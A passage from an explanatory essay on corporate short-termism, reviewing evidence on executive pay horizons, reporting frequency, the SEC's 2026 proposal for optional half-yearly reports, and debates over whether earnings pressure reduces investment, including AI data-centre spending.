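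Because the deadlines were staggered, it is unlikely that boards had matched vesting to a fall in good projects, or that companies sped up vesting and cut investment because they were struggling. In a 2014 draft covering 5,373 companies, Ladika and Sautner also found no sign that the groups' investment had differed in this way before the new standard. But the method measures the effect only at companies whose decision to speed up vesting depended on the deadline. Companies that valued their vesting periods too much to give them up might have reacted differently. The standard also lowered reported profit at companies that still had options to expense, so some managers may have cut investment to offset that, rather than because they could sell sooner.

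The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the 2014 draft, capital spending fell by $3 million at the median company, and research spending showed no clear fall. The later drafts combine the two kinds of spending. In Sautner's 2016 summary, investment fell by 41 percent of its earlier average for each standard deviation increase in the share of options that vested early. That seems a very large response. By contrast, the estimated rise in option exercises shrank from sixfold in 2014 to threefold in 2016 and 65 percent in the published paper.

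The 2014 draft also found that companies that sped up vesting trailed the stock market by about 14 percent over the next two years, adjusted for risk. The lost investment may have hurt shareholders, although these companies may have been weaker to begin with.

### Executives who are about to leave

Early vesting also reduced what chief executives lost by quitting. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, a study of the same event, found that they could keep 33 percent more options when they left, and that the rate of voluntary departures rose from 5 percent to 21 percent. Sautner's 2016 summary gave a smaller rise, from 6.9 percent to 11 percent. More chief executives were therefore near the end of their tenure, when research spending tends to be lower (Dechow and Sloan, 1991).

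That finding is hard to interpret because companies often replace chief executives after poor results, and a struggling company would probably spend less on research whoever was in charge. A departing chief executive may also reasonably leave a five-year research program for a successor to approve.

Later work gives limited support to the idea that executives generally invest less in their last years in office. Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2016), cited by Edmans and colleagues, found that investment rises with a chief executive's time in office, though this overall rise could hide a fall at the end. Edmans and colleagues themselves found no clear link between investment growth and either age or time in office. Xu (2012), cited by Ladika and Sautner, used chief executives' employment contracts to show that shorter horizons can even lead to better acquisitions.

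Edmans and colleagues used two broad measures of investment. On one, older chief executives cut investment in quarters when their stock vested, while younger ones didn't clearly do so. On the other, the difference between older and younger executives could have been chance. These results weakly favour Stein's account of experienced managers over Narayanan's.

### Votes for longer-term pay

If shortening executives' horizons lowers investment, lengthening them should raise it. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, tested this with shareholder proposals, which shareholders put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. They found 808 proposals between 1997 and 2012 that asked boards to pay executives more in stock they couldn't sell soon, options they couldn't exercise soon, or long-term incentive plans, which pay out if executives meet goals over several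 years.

Most of the proposals failed by wide margins, but 65 finished within five points of the required majority. At Lucent Technologies, a telecoms equipment maker, one passed in 2005 with 50.1 percent of the vote. Flammer and Bansal found no bunching of results just above the required majority, so close votes allow a cleaner comparison than earnings forecasts do. They also found no clear differences before the vote between companies where a proposal narrowly passed and those where one narrowly failed.

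On the day of the meeting, shares in companies that narrowly passed a proposal did 1.14 percentage points better than shares in companies that narrowly rejected one (standard error 0.39). Research spending at the companies that passed a proposal was higher by 0.4 to 0.5 percent of assets over the next four years, compared with an average of 3.9 percent. Their operating profit didn't clearly change at first, but two to four years after the vote it was higher by 0.9 percent of assets. They also applied for more patents that were eventually granted. The votes weren't binding on boards, but long-term pay rose afterwards.

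The share-price result looks large for an advisory vote. The median company in the sample was worth $14.2 billion, so 1.14 percent is about $160 million. Investors may have been reacting partly to learning that shareholders were willing to overrule the board, which could affect much more than pay. The figure comes from curves fitted to all 808 votes, including the lopsided ones. Simply comparing the 65 closest votes gives 1.42 points, and comparing the 152 votes within ten points of the passing threshold gives 0.68, which could be chance. The estimates are all positive, but their size depends on a few dozen companies. Flammer and Bansal add that the findings apply to large companies with activist shareholders and may not hold elsewhere.

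### Gaming a multi-year plan

Executives' horizons shorten as a three-year pay plan nears its end. Suppose a plan pays the chief executive a fixed fraction of the company's total profit over three years, and skipping $1.0 million of upkeep leads to a $1.5 million breakdown the following year. In the first or second year, the chief executive does the upkeep, because the breakdown would also fall within the plan. In the third year, the chief executive skips it, because the saving counts toward the plan's profit and the breakdown doesn't. Research that takes five years to pay off falls outside the plan from the start.

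Companies can reduce this problem by starting a new plan every year. The table shows the effect on each plan if the chief executive skips the upkeep in year 3 and the breakdown follows in year 4.

| Plan | Years it counts | Effect on the plan's total profit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 3 | +$1.0 million |
| Second | 2 to 4 | −$0.5 million |
| Third | 3 to 5 | −$0.5 million |
| Fourth | 4 to 6 | −$1.5 million |

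Skipping the upkeep loses the chief executive $1.5 million across the four plans, so one who expects to hold all of them does the upkeep. But the gains and losses in the first three plans cancel out exactly, and the whole loss comes from the fourth, which hasn't started yet. A chief executive who leaves at the end of year 3 avoids it, as does one who persuades the board to set an easier goal for the fourth plan because costs are expected to rise.

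Goals that pay all or nothing make gaming easier. Suppose one of a chief executive's pay plans is $1 million short of its profit goal and the others are far above or far below theirs. Only the first plan's result can still change the executive's pay, and skipping enough maintenance secures that payout. A chief executive who has already met the goal has the opposite incentive, to bring next year's costs forward, because extra profit no longer raises the payout. A 2010 study cited by Edmans and colleagues found that about 23 percent of performance conditions on vesting use accounting figures such as profit, and 46 percent use the share price.

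Share-price goals partly solve the end-date problem, because the price on the last day reflects the profits that investors expect afterwards. They work less well for upkeep, since investors can't mark the shares down for worn parts they don't know about. Longer vesting can even add to short-term pressure. Laux (2012) showed in a theoretical model that chief executives with a lot of unvested stock may focus more on short-term results, because they would lose the stock if the board fired them.

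## What happens when firms must report more often

If quarterly reports encourage managers to look only a few months ahead, regulators might help by requiring listed companies to report less often, though the upkeep example suggests that the direct effect would be small. Suppose a company skips $1.0 million of upkeep in January and the part fails in May, at a cost of $1.5 million. With quarterly reports, skipping raises profit in the first quarter and lowers it in the second. With half-yearly reports, both amounts fall in the same report, so the manager gains nothing by skipping. But if the part fails the following January, the saving and the loss fall in different reports under either rule.

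Reporting every six months would mainly stop managers from moving profit by a few months. Economists who blame frequent reporting for larger losses argue instead that early results mislead investors about projects that pay off slowly.

### A slow project and a quick one

*How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2012; published 2014) turns this argument into a model. A company's manager has some private evidence about whether the market is good or bad, and can do nothing, start a slow project or start a quick one. Both projects cost the same. The slow one is worth more in either kind of market, but the quick one brings in more cash in the first period. Investors can see how much the company has invested, but not which project it chose or what the manager knows.

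In the model, some shareholders will sell after the first period and the rest after the second, and the manager only wants to get them a good price. There are no bonuses, selfish managers or earnings targets.

In Gigler and colleagues' model, a company that never reported results would never invest. Any reward for investing would attract managers who expected to fail as well as those who expected to succeed. They assume good markets are uncommon, so the average project would then lose money, and investors would mark down every company that invested. Reports solve this problem by deterring managers with weak evidence, who expect poor results to lower the share price.

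A single report after the second period only partly disciplines managers. Shareholders who sell early receive a price based on what investors believe about the average project, so some managers start projects they privately expect to lose money. An extra report after the first period makes starting such projects less attractive. Gigler and colleagues prove that with two reports a manager needs stronger evidence before investing, provided that the manager still chooses the slow project.

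The extra report can also push the manager towards the quick project. This example uses invented numbers in a simplified version of the model. Each project costs $100 million. The slow one is worth $200 million in a good market and $50 million in a bad one, and the quick one is worth $20 million less in either market. Investors think there is a 60 percent chance that the market is good, and they expect the manager to choose the slow project. Each report is either strong or weak.

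| Chance of a strong report | Slow project | Quick project |
|---|---|---|
| After the first period, in a good market | 50% | 80% |
| After the first period, in a bad market | 20% | 50% |
| After the second period, in a good market | 80% | 70% |
| After the second period, in a bad market | 20% | 10% |

A strong first report raises investors' estimate of the probability that the market is good to 79 percent, and a weak one lowers it to 48 percent. After subtracting the project's cost, investors add $68 million to the company's value in the first case and $23 million in the second. The quick project makes a strong first report 30 points more likely, which raises the expected price for early sellers by about $14 million. It also makes a strong second report 10 points less likely, which lowers the expected price for later sellers by about $9 million. If more than about 39 percent of shareholders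 plan to sell early, the manager chooses the quick project. As in Stein's model, investors anticipate this choice and value the company $20 million lower, which leaves everyone worse off.

Without the first report, the manager's choice of project affects only the second price, not the price that early sellers get, so the manager always picks the slow project, however impatient the shareholders are. But the report also weakens the incentive to make bad investments. A manager who privately puts the chance of a good market at 25 percent should not invest, because the slow project would be worth only $87.5 million. Investing still adds $40 million to the price that early sellers get if there is no first report, compared with $35 million on average if there is one.

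Gigler and colleagues conclude that frequent reporting is better when shareholders are patient, because it stops bad projects without any downside. When shareholders are impatient, it is better only if the bad projects it stops would have lost more than the company gives up by choosing quick projects over slow ones. The model doesn't show how impatient real shareholders are. It also compares a report that arrives too early with no early report, but even a half-yearly report is early for a factory that takes five years to pay off.

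In an experiment by Bhojraj and Libby, managers about to issue shares favoured short-term earnings, which supports the basic mechanism. They also varied how often the managers had to report. Gigler and colleagues note that the managers became short-sighted when both share-price pressure and reporting frequency were high, even when they could volunteer extra information to investors.

### US rules as an experiment

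Every US listed company now has to report quarterly, so researchers can't compare companies that do with companies that don't. Both kinds existed for much of the twentieth century. The New York Stock Exchange pressed its companies to report quarterly in the 1920s, and by the mid-1950s about 90 percent of its active domestic companies did. The smaller American Stock Exchange held back until 1962, partly because it feared that the burden would drive companies away.

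The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, moved more slowly. It has required annual reports since the 1930s. According to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), it required certain companies to publish quarterly sales figures in 1946 and dropped the rule in 1953. In those years it also twice proposed requiring quarterly income figures, but backed down after companies objected. In 1955 it began requiring half-yearly reports with a few lines from the income statement. In October 1970 it replaced these with quarterly reports on the new Form 10-Q, after an internal review recommended quarterly reporting.

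Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, used these staggered changes to study investment between 1950 and 1970. They found 545 cases in which an outside body had pushed a company to report more often. Some companies moved to half-yearly reports in 1955, some moved to quarterly reports under pressure from the American Stock Exchange around 1962, and others did so around the SEC's 1970 rule. Kraft and colleagues paired each one with a company of similar size in the same broad industry that already reported quarterly. They then calculated

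effect = change in investment at the affected company − change at its partner

over the five years before and after the switch. A recession that hit both companies equally would cancel out.

Capital spending at the affected companies fell by 1.9 percent of assets relative to their matched partners, or 1.8 percent after allowing for differences in growth prospects, profit, debt and cash. Companies in the wider sample spent on average 8.6 percent of assets a year, so the fall was about a fifth of normal spending. For a company with the average $88 million in assets, the fall came to about $1.7 million a year. Growth in fixed assets after depreciation, another measure of investment, fell by 1.5 percent of assets. The declines lasted at least five years.

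The two groups' investment had moved in parallel in the two years before the switch, which is evidence that it would have continued to do so without the switch. The result also held under several changes to the method. Counting only companies that reacted to the SEC's own rules gave falls of 1.7 to 2.4 percent of assets. Matching on narrower industries gave falls of 1.3 percent for capital spending and 1.7 percent for fixed assets.

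The fall in capital spending is surprising, because cutting it does little for this year's profit. Kraft and colleagues explain the fall with the Gigler argument. A new plant may take a year or two to win customers. Investors may conclude after a few poor quarters that it was a mistake, and a manager who expects that reaction doesn't build it.

The study couldn't measure research because more than 80 percent of the observations had no figure for it. *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation* (Fu, Kraft and co-authors, 2020) covers the same period and finds that companies innovated less after they began to report more often.

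### Wasteful projects or good ones

Companies may have invested less because investors were watching them more closely and managers stopped wasting money. We can't tell from the size of the fall whether this is why. In the Gigler model, a manager who swaps a slow project for a quick one spends just as much, so total spending falls only when managers turn projects down, and some of those projects deserve to be turned down. Kraft and colleagues therefore looked for signs of which projects companies had dropped.

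The companies that had to report more often earned less on each dollar of assets, whereas a company that stops wasting money should earn more. Their profit relative to assets hardly changed in the first two years, then fell by 1.4 percentage points in the next three. Sales per dollar of assets also fell, though that estimate was only marginally significant. Sales growth dropped by five to six percentage points, but this is weaker evidence, because a company that invests less will usually grow more slowly whether or not the canceled projects were worthwhile.

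Kraft and colleagues also split industries by how quickly new investment raised profit. Investment fell by about 3 percent of assets in the slow industries and showed no clear fall in the fast ones. If companies had been cutting waste generally, investment should have fallen in both groups. Companies also did not cut their cash, inventories or unpaid customer bills, which pay off quickly. However, investments earned an average of 26 percent of their six-year payoff in the first year, with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points, so many industries may be in the wrong half.

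These tests suggest that companies gave up worthwhile projects rather than cut waste, and the fall in profitability is the hardest result to explain if they were cutting waste. But before the switch, the affected companies invested more, grew faster and earned more than the companies they were matched with, and afterwards the two groups looked about the same. Young companies past their best years would follow a similar path even without a change in reporting. Controlling for company age and past retained profits made little difference, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. Kraft and colleagues claim only that short-termism explains at least part of the fall.

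The headline estimate also combines companies that went from annual to half-yearly reports with companies that went on to quarterly ones, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if companies switched from quarterly back to half-yearly reports.

Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2012) found that frequent reporting in the same period reduced the return that shareholders required, presumably because better-informed investors took less risk. A lower cost of capital should encourage investment, so investment fell despite this benefit. However, Butler, Kraft and Weiss (2007) found little evidence that compulsory quarterly reports brought news into share prices sooner, which is one of the reports' main purposes.

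### Europe's milder rules

In 2004 the European Parliament rejected compulsory quarterly accounts, partly out of concern about short-termism. The EU instead required short written statements about the first and third quarters. Kraft and colleagues describe two studies of this change that seem to conflict. Ernstberger and co-authors (2016) found that companies did more real earnings management to reach quarterly benchmarks. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2016) used a method much like that of the US study and found no fall in fixed-asset investment.

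The second result isn't surprising, because the statements contained so little. In the UK, 94 percent of the companies that had to start issuing them gave no quarterly sales or profit, and in the Gigler model an early report changes the manager's choice only if it contains numbers that investors can react to. It is harder to see why a statement without profit figures would encourage companies to make their quarterly profit look better. Gigler and colleagues describe an earlier version of the Ernstberger study, which compared quarterly with half-yearly reporters across EU countries and found the strongest effect where shareholders had short horizons and few analysts monitored the company.

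Delaying a purchase is also different from not starting a larger project. A manager who delays buying laboratory equipment until July to improve the June figures may still buy all of it, so a study of total investment over several years would not show the delay. And a manager could stop delaying purchases without ever starting a larger project.

The EU dropped the written statements in 2013, and the UK also ended its requirement. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found that few UK companies stopped reporting quarterly and that investment did not rise. Because so few stopped, we can learn more from the UK about what companies do when they have a choice than about what happens when they report less. The companies that did stop chose to, so they may already have had patient shareholders. Unilever, the consumer goods company, had stopped voluntarily in 2009. Paul Polman, then its chief executive,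 later wrote that "better decisions are being made" and that managers no longer discussed delaying a product launch to suit the quarter. But he was describing his own policy, and we can't tell from one company what would have happened if it had kept reporting quarterly.

Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2016) offer one reason why few companies stop reporting quarterly when the rules allow it. In their model, managers would like to promise to reveal less so that they could invest for the long term. But once results are in, companies with good numbers want to publish them, and investors suspect that silent companies have bad ones. Companies therefore reveal a lot and invest too little for the long term, even when no rule requires them to report.

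### The SEC's proposal

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting US companies replace their three quarterly 10-Qs a year with one report on a new Form 10-S, covering the first six months. They would still file an annual report. President Trump had called for an end to mandatory quarterly reports in 2018 and again in September 2025. The EU, the UK and Australia require only half-yearly reports (Stout, *SEC's Semiannual Reporting Proposal*), and foreign companies on US exchanges can already report every six months.

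The SEC argues mainly that a company can judge which reporting frequency suits its budget, stage of development and investors, and that lighter rules could persuade more companies to join the stock market or stay on it. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has noted that about 4,700 companies are listed on US exchanges, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997. Supporters also argue that quarterly reporting encourages short-termism. FCLTGlobal, which promotes long-term investing, told the SEC that the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions and attracts short-term investors.

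Professor Tzachi Zach of Ohio State University counted more than 108,000 public comments on the proposal by July 18, of which about 107,800 opposed it and 255 supported it, the CFA Institute reported. The total includes form letters, so it partly reflects how well opponents organized. LexBlog's *Commenting on the Comment Letters* (2026) found that companies, their lawyers and their accountants generally favoured the change, but the drug maker Eli Lilly was the only company its author had seen announce that it would switch.

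Some opponents of the SEC's proposal want to keep the information that quarterly reports provide. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, calls the 10-Q a "reality check" on share valuations and doubts that it discourages companies from listing (*Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting*, 2026). The Shadow SEC (2026), a group of law professors, prefers to keep quarterly reports compulsory and regards an optional system as second best. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (CCMR, 2026), a research group, reviewed the academic evidence and found the potential benefits unclear.

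Others doubt that a move to half-yearly reporting would make managers more patient. AFREF, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, blames executive pay and activist hedge funds for short-termism. It quotes a study of UK companies that called half-yearly reporting "not an effective remedy for undue corporate emphasis on short-termism".

Most companies announce their quarterly earnings in a press release before they file the 10-Q. *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), written by accounting academics who support the proposal and posted on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, cites a study of more than 240,000 filings from 1996 to 2006. Li and Ramesh (2009) found that share prices hardly moved when a 10-Q followed such a release, as about 80 percent did. If so, investors may lose little when a company stops filing 10-Qs. But its managers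 also gain little freedom, because investors learn from the press release whether the company has met its target.

### Forecasts, guidance and the press release

The SEC's proposal allows a company to file half-yearly and still announce its profit every quarter, which lawyers call a hybrid approach. *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) predicts that many companies that switch will do this, at least at first. One reason is that companies usually bar insiders from trading from around the end of a quarter until the results are out, and a quarterly announcement lets them trade again. Executives whose shares have just vested therefore have a personal reason to keep the quarterly announcements, even though these put them under pressure.

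The hybrid approach could even make it easier to hide research cuts. An independent accountant must review the figures in a 10-Q, but the proposal doesn't require a review of voluntary quarterly releases, and companies choose what to put in them. D'Souza, Ramesh and Shen (2010) found that managers who seemed to intervene more in their reported earnings gave less supporting detail in their releases. Tong and Zhang found that investors seem to mark down companies that visibly cut research to protect profit, but investors need figures for research spending to do this. A company that published its quarterly earnings without those figures would still have an earnings target to meet, but would face less scrutiny of how it met it.

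Some critics of short-termism would therefore leave the reports alone and end earnings guidance, a company's own forecast of its coming profit. In the *Wall Street Journal* in 2018, the investor Warren Buffett and Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, urged companies to stop giving quarterly profit forecasts but defended quarterly reports. Unlike a report of past results, a forecast gives managers a number to hit. Analysts base their own forecasts partly on guidance, and a company looks worse if it misses a range it has named. Guidance is voluntary, so companies can stop giving it without any action by regulators. Google declined to give guidance when it went public in 2004, saying that it didn't want to lose sight of its long-term goals.

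Ending guidance wouldn't remove the target, because analysts would still publish forecasts and investors would still compare profit with the year before. Forecasts might also become less accurate, which could produce more surprises. Guidance can ease the pressure when managers use it to talk analysts down to a figure the company can reach. The effect of stopping guidance is also hard to measure, because companies choose whether to stop, and those that do may already be more patient or may be hiding bad news.

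The academics' letter raises another problem with letting companies choose how often to report. One company's results help investors judge its competitors, its suppliers and the economy. The company has no reason to consider those benefits, so it might report too rarely for the market as a whole. But a company that reports often and neglects long-term projects also harms others if its research would have helped them, so the argument doesn't show that quarterly reporting is the right frequency.

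Comments on the SEC's proposed rule were due by July 6, 2026, and the agency still listed it as a proposal on July 31. On November 23, the law firm A&O Shearman wrote in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) that final rules from the SEC's wider program were expected in early 2027, though it did not name this one, and warned that a later administration might reverse them. The next day, a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates its harms. If the SEC adopts the rule, the first companies could switch in 2027.

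## Whether the pressure does harm on balance

The SEC's case for half-yearly reports depends on short-termism being costly enough to be worth fixing, and many economists and lawyers doubt that it is. Most of these sceptics accept that some managers give up good investments to meet a target, but they deny that the losses are large across the economy. Some think the pressure saves shareholders more than it costs them.

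*Are U.S. Companies Too Short‐Term Oriented?* (Kaplan, 2018) makes the simplest argument against net harm. Critics have been accusing US companies of sacrificing the future for at least 40 years, so Kaplan argues that the damage should have shown up by now, but he finds no erosion of corporate profitability. Forty years is long enough for most neglected research to affect profits, so it is hard to believe that companies have been sacrificing their future at an increasing rate.

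A steady loss is harder to rule out this way because it produces no downward trend. In the earlier example from Stein's model, a company that borrows $10 million from next year's profit every year reports annual earnings $4.7 million lower than it otherwise would. Neglecting upkeep can even make a company look more profitable. Suppose a company could spend $1.0 million on a project that returns 100 percent and another $1.0 million on upkeep that returns 50 percent. If the manager rejects the upkeep, the company's average return on investment is 100 percent instead of 75, but the company is $0.36 million poorer.

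### Signs in the whole economy

In *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact*, Roe (2018), a Harvard law professor, agrees that the supposed causes of short-termism, share trading and campaigns by activist investors, both increased in recent decades. If they were crippling US companies, he reasons, capital spending should have fallen faster in the United States than in countries where companies depend less on stock markets. Companies should also have run short of cash as they bought back their own shares, and research spending should have dropped.

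US capital spending fell relative to the size of the economy, but it fell about twice as fast in the rest of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Of the 23 other members Roe lists, 21 had steeper declines. He attributes much of the recent US weakness to the 2008–2009 recession. American factories were using 75 percent of capacity in January 2017, compared with 81 percent before the crisis, and a company with idle machines has little reason to buy more.

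These comparisons are good evidence that American stock markets didn't cause the decline in capital spending. But earnings pressure should do less damage to capital spending than to other investment. Research is a better test because spending on it lowers profit immediately. Roe (2022) reports in *Looking for the Economy-Wide Effects of Stock Market Short-Termism* that US corporate research has grown faster than the economy since the 1970s. The international comparison is less clear for research than for capital spending. Research relative to GDP rose more in the United States than in the average OECD country, but somewhat less than in the other countries pooled together, which gives large economies such as Germany more weight.

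Roe concedes that research and investment might have been higher still without the pressure. In *Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact* (2022), a chapter of his book on the subject, he says research plainly isn't falling, and the question is whether it is rising fast enough. That can't be settled from national totals, because Terry's estimate of the damage, 0.05 percentage points of growth a year, would be too small to distinguish from the economy's ordinary swings. Roe and Terry therefore disagree less than they seem to, since Roe rejects a catastrophe and Terry estimates a small loss that compounds.

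Roe also argues that even if studies of individual companies show some listed ones cutting worthwhile research, it doesn't follow that the economy does less of it, because start-ups and other private companies may do the work instead. He calls that inference a fallacy of composition. His argument holds fairly well for research, since a scientist whose project a drug company cancels can take the idea to a start-up. It doesn't hold for maintenance, because a competitor can't replace the worn parts in someone else's plant.

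### Where the paid-out money goes

Critics of short-termism often argue that companies pay shareholders so much that little is left to invest. Between 2007 and 2016, companies in the S&P 500 spent $4.2 trillion buying back their own shares and $2.8 trillion on dividends, which together came to 96 percent of their profits.

Fried and Wang (2017), in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows*, reply that money also flows from investors to companies. Companies sell new shares to investors and pay employees in shares that the employees later sell. If a company buys back $100 million of shares and gives employees $60 million of new ones, which they sell, investors as a group have received only $40 million, and the company has paid $60 million of wages in shares instead of cash. After subtracting all new shares, Fried and Wang find that S&P 500 companies paid out 50 percent of their profits. Smaller listed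 companies took in $407 billion more from investors than they paid out, so the figure for all listed companies is 41 percent.

Profit also understates what companies had available to invest, because companies subtract research spending to calculate it. Fried and Wang add that spending back, after tax, and estimate that listed companies had $6.6 trillion left for research, equipment and other investment over the decade. The companies' cash holdings grew from $3.3 trillion to $4.9 trillion. Some of the money listed companies paid out probably reached private companies, since venture capital and private equity funds were raising more than $200 billion a year, though Fried and Wang can't trace it directly.

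Newer work on buybacks also supports the sceptics. Elliot Tobin and Charles Wang found that corporate investment rose by 8 to 10 percent after 17 countries legalized buybacks, according to the Cato Institute. Some of those countries may have loosened other financial rules at the same time, which would also encourage investment.

These figures are evidence against the claim that payouts starve companies of cash, but they don't test Stein's model, in which a manager skips upkeep without being short of cash. The company in the worked example earns $49 million a quarter and can easily afford a $1.0 million repair, but the repair would make it miss its forecast. Fried and Wang infer from the growing cash piles that companies had run out of good opportunities. Cash would also have accumulated if managers had rejected good opportunities to protect their earnings. Fried and Wang acknowledge that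 their analysis doesn't show whether shareholder pressure leads some companies to pay out too much.

### Listed and private companies

Private companies have no share price to protect, so they may show how listed companies would invest without the pressure. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compares the two using anonymous accounts that US accounting firms supplied for their private clients. The sample covers 99,040 private and 4,360 listed companies between 2001 and 2011. The median listed company had $392 million of assets and the median private company $1.2 million, so Asker and his co-authors matched companies of similar size in the same industry.

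The private companies invested substantially more than their listed matches and responded about four times as strongly when investment opportunities improved. Asker and colleagues sorted industries by how much share prices move when companies report surprising earnings, which plays a similar role to α₀ in Stein's model. Where prices didn't react to earnings news, listed and private companies responded equally to new opportunities. The more prices reacted, the less listed companies responded to opportunities, while private companies' responses didn't change. Managers who simply preferred a quiet life would probably not produce that pattern.

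Companies choose whether to list, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that matching can't remove. To address this, Asker and colleagues followed companies that joined the stock market without raising new money, so that only their ownership changed. These companies invested more and responded more to opportunities in the five years before listing than afterwards. The test is useful but not decisive, because owners may choose to list when their opportunities peak.

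The comparison also depends on private companies feeling less short-term pressure. This is plausible because many are run by their owners, but in the 2003 survey, executives at private companies were just as willing as those at listed companies to cut discretionary spending near the end of a quarter.

Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment differences between public and private firms*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using tax returns from a representative sample of US corporations. They found that similar listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical capital, but listed companies spent roughly 50 percent more on research relative to their assets, and research's share of their investment was 7.4 percentage points larger. If earnings pressure were the main influence, listed companies should have spent less on research. An earlier version, *The Long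 and Short of It* (2018), also followed companies over time and found that the research share rose after they listed and fell when they went private.

The two results may partly reflect different samples. Most companies that list raise money they can spend on research, while Asker and colleagues chose companies that raised none. Studies of single industries also conflict. Albert Sheen found that private chemical companies invested better than listed ones, much as Asker and colleagues did, but Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard found that listed natural gas producers responded more to changes in gas prices. Asker and colleagues think the effect of a listing depends on how strongly investors in the industry react to earnings.

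Being listed makes it cheaper for a company to raise money but also exposes its managers to the share price, and these comparisons measure the combined effect. If Feldman and colleagues are right, being listed increases research on balance. A listed company could still do less research than it would with the same access to money and no earnings target.

Companies that leave the stock market provide another test. If earnings pressure wasted a lot of value, taking a company private should recover some of it. Sreedhar Bharath, Amy Dittmar and Jagadeesh Sivadasan studied US manufacturers that went private and found no gains in productivity afterwards, which supports the sceptics. But a buyout usually loads a company with debt, and the interest payments give managers a new reason to favour immediate cash.

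### Record spending on AI

In July 2026 the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation told the SEC that the AI boom is powerful evidence against the theory that quarterly reporting discourages long-term projects. Listed companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, chip factories and basic research while reporting every quarter. The Committee cites an estimate by the investment firm Bridgewater that big technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026. If the theory were right, the Committee argues, these are the projects companies would avoid, but investors have instead rewarded them with higher share prices.

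The boom is evidence against the idea that investors refuse to pay for distant profits, but Stein never held that idea. In his model, managers first cut the spending that investors can't see. Data centres are easy to see, since companies announce their building plans and analysts ask about them on earnings calls. A manager whose shares rise when the company announces a data centre has a short-term reason to build one.

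Depreciation also softens the effect on profit. A company that spends $10 billion on servers and spreads the cost over six years subtracts only about $420 million from each quarter's profit.

The argument is stronger against theories that predict underinvestment in visible projects too. Asker and colleagues show in a model that managers can invest too little even when investors see all the spending, because investors don't know how much the company should invest. In Gigler and colleagues' model, managers avoid slow projects because weak early results would lower the share price. Yet companies are building data centres, which are slow projects. Investors may expect and tolerate early losses on AI, as they do with young biotechnology firms. If so, these theories matter less wherever investors are already enthusiastic.

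Most of this spending also comes from giant technology companies, and Asker and colleagues found that the largest tenth of listed companies responded to new opportunities much more strongly than the rest. So even if the theory is right, we should not expect to find underinvestment at these companies, and we can infer little from their spending about maintenance at a mid-sized manufacturer.

High investment isn't necessarily good either. Bebchuk and Stole's model predicts that companies will spend too much on an investment when investors can see its size but can't judge its quality, which may describe AI fairly well. Hellwig (2026), in *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis*, also predicts overinvestment, but for a different reason. In his model, today's shareholders decide how much to invest and then sell to new owners at a price that overreacts to news. Good news makes the price too high, and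 if the news is bad enough, the shareholders can close the business and limit their losses. They therefore invest too much at the start and sometimes close businesses worth keeping.

Across the economy, these mistakes put money in the wrong companies, which lowers profits and share prices and can leave total investment too low even while some companies spend record amounts. Hellwig's paper is pure theory, so it shows that this is possible but not that it is happening in AI.

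### Short horizons by choice

Some economists think shareholders want managers to have a short horizon. A poor manager can go undetected on a long project, because nobody can tell for years whether it has failed. A manager may also enjoy running long projects, or use them to become harder to replace. If the board can't tell the good long projects from the bad ones, it may do better to discourage them all.

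Suppose a manager wants to start ten long projects that cost $1.0 million each. Six are sound and worth $1.36 million each today. The other four are pet projects worth $0.4 million each. The board can't tell which are which. If it lets the manager do all ten, the company gains $2.16 million on the sound projects and loses $2.4 million on the others, a net loss of $0.24 million. A rule that in effect forbids long projects would block six good investments but still leave shareholders better off. If only three of the ten were pet projects, the company would gain $0.72 million without the rule. The board should impose the rule only if more than 37.5 percent of the projects are bad.

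Boards can discourage projects without banning them. In Terry's model, the penalty for missing a forecast makes each project slightly less attractive to the manager, who drops the weakest ones first. The same reasoning applies as with a ban, and it changes how we should read much of the evidence. An executive who admits to cancelling a worthwhile project may be describing a loss from a policy that saved the company more elsewhere. Surveys and individual cases show the good projects that companies lost, but rarely the bad ones that managers never dared to propose.

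In this account, shareholders chose the short horizon, so lengthening it should lower the company's value. Flammer and Bansal found instead that share prices rose when shareholders narrowly voted for longer-term pay. Edmans and colleagues looked for signs that companies were cutting waste when executives' shares vested, and found none. These results suggest that many boards set horizons too short even for their own shareholders, although some pressure may still be justified.

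The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues that frequent reporting disciplines managers, citing a 2026 study by Stephen Hillegeist and colleagues. The study found that profitability rose for up to five years after US and European companies began reporting more often. Kraft and colleagues had found that profitability fell in their US sample, and until someone explains the difference, neither result can settle whether the pressure improved investment. Kraft and colleagues also concluded that short-termism explained at least part of the fall in investment, but the Committee tells the SEC that they attributed it to better monitoring of managers.

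Hellwig raises a different problem: shareholders change. In his model, long-term contracts for managers and higher debt both raise the company's market value, which pleases the shareholders who choose them, but the effect on people who buy the shares later is ambiguous. A policy that current shareholders freely choose may therefore not be one that current and future shareholders would have agreed on together.

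### When other people share the benefits

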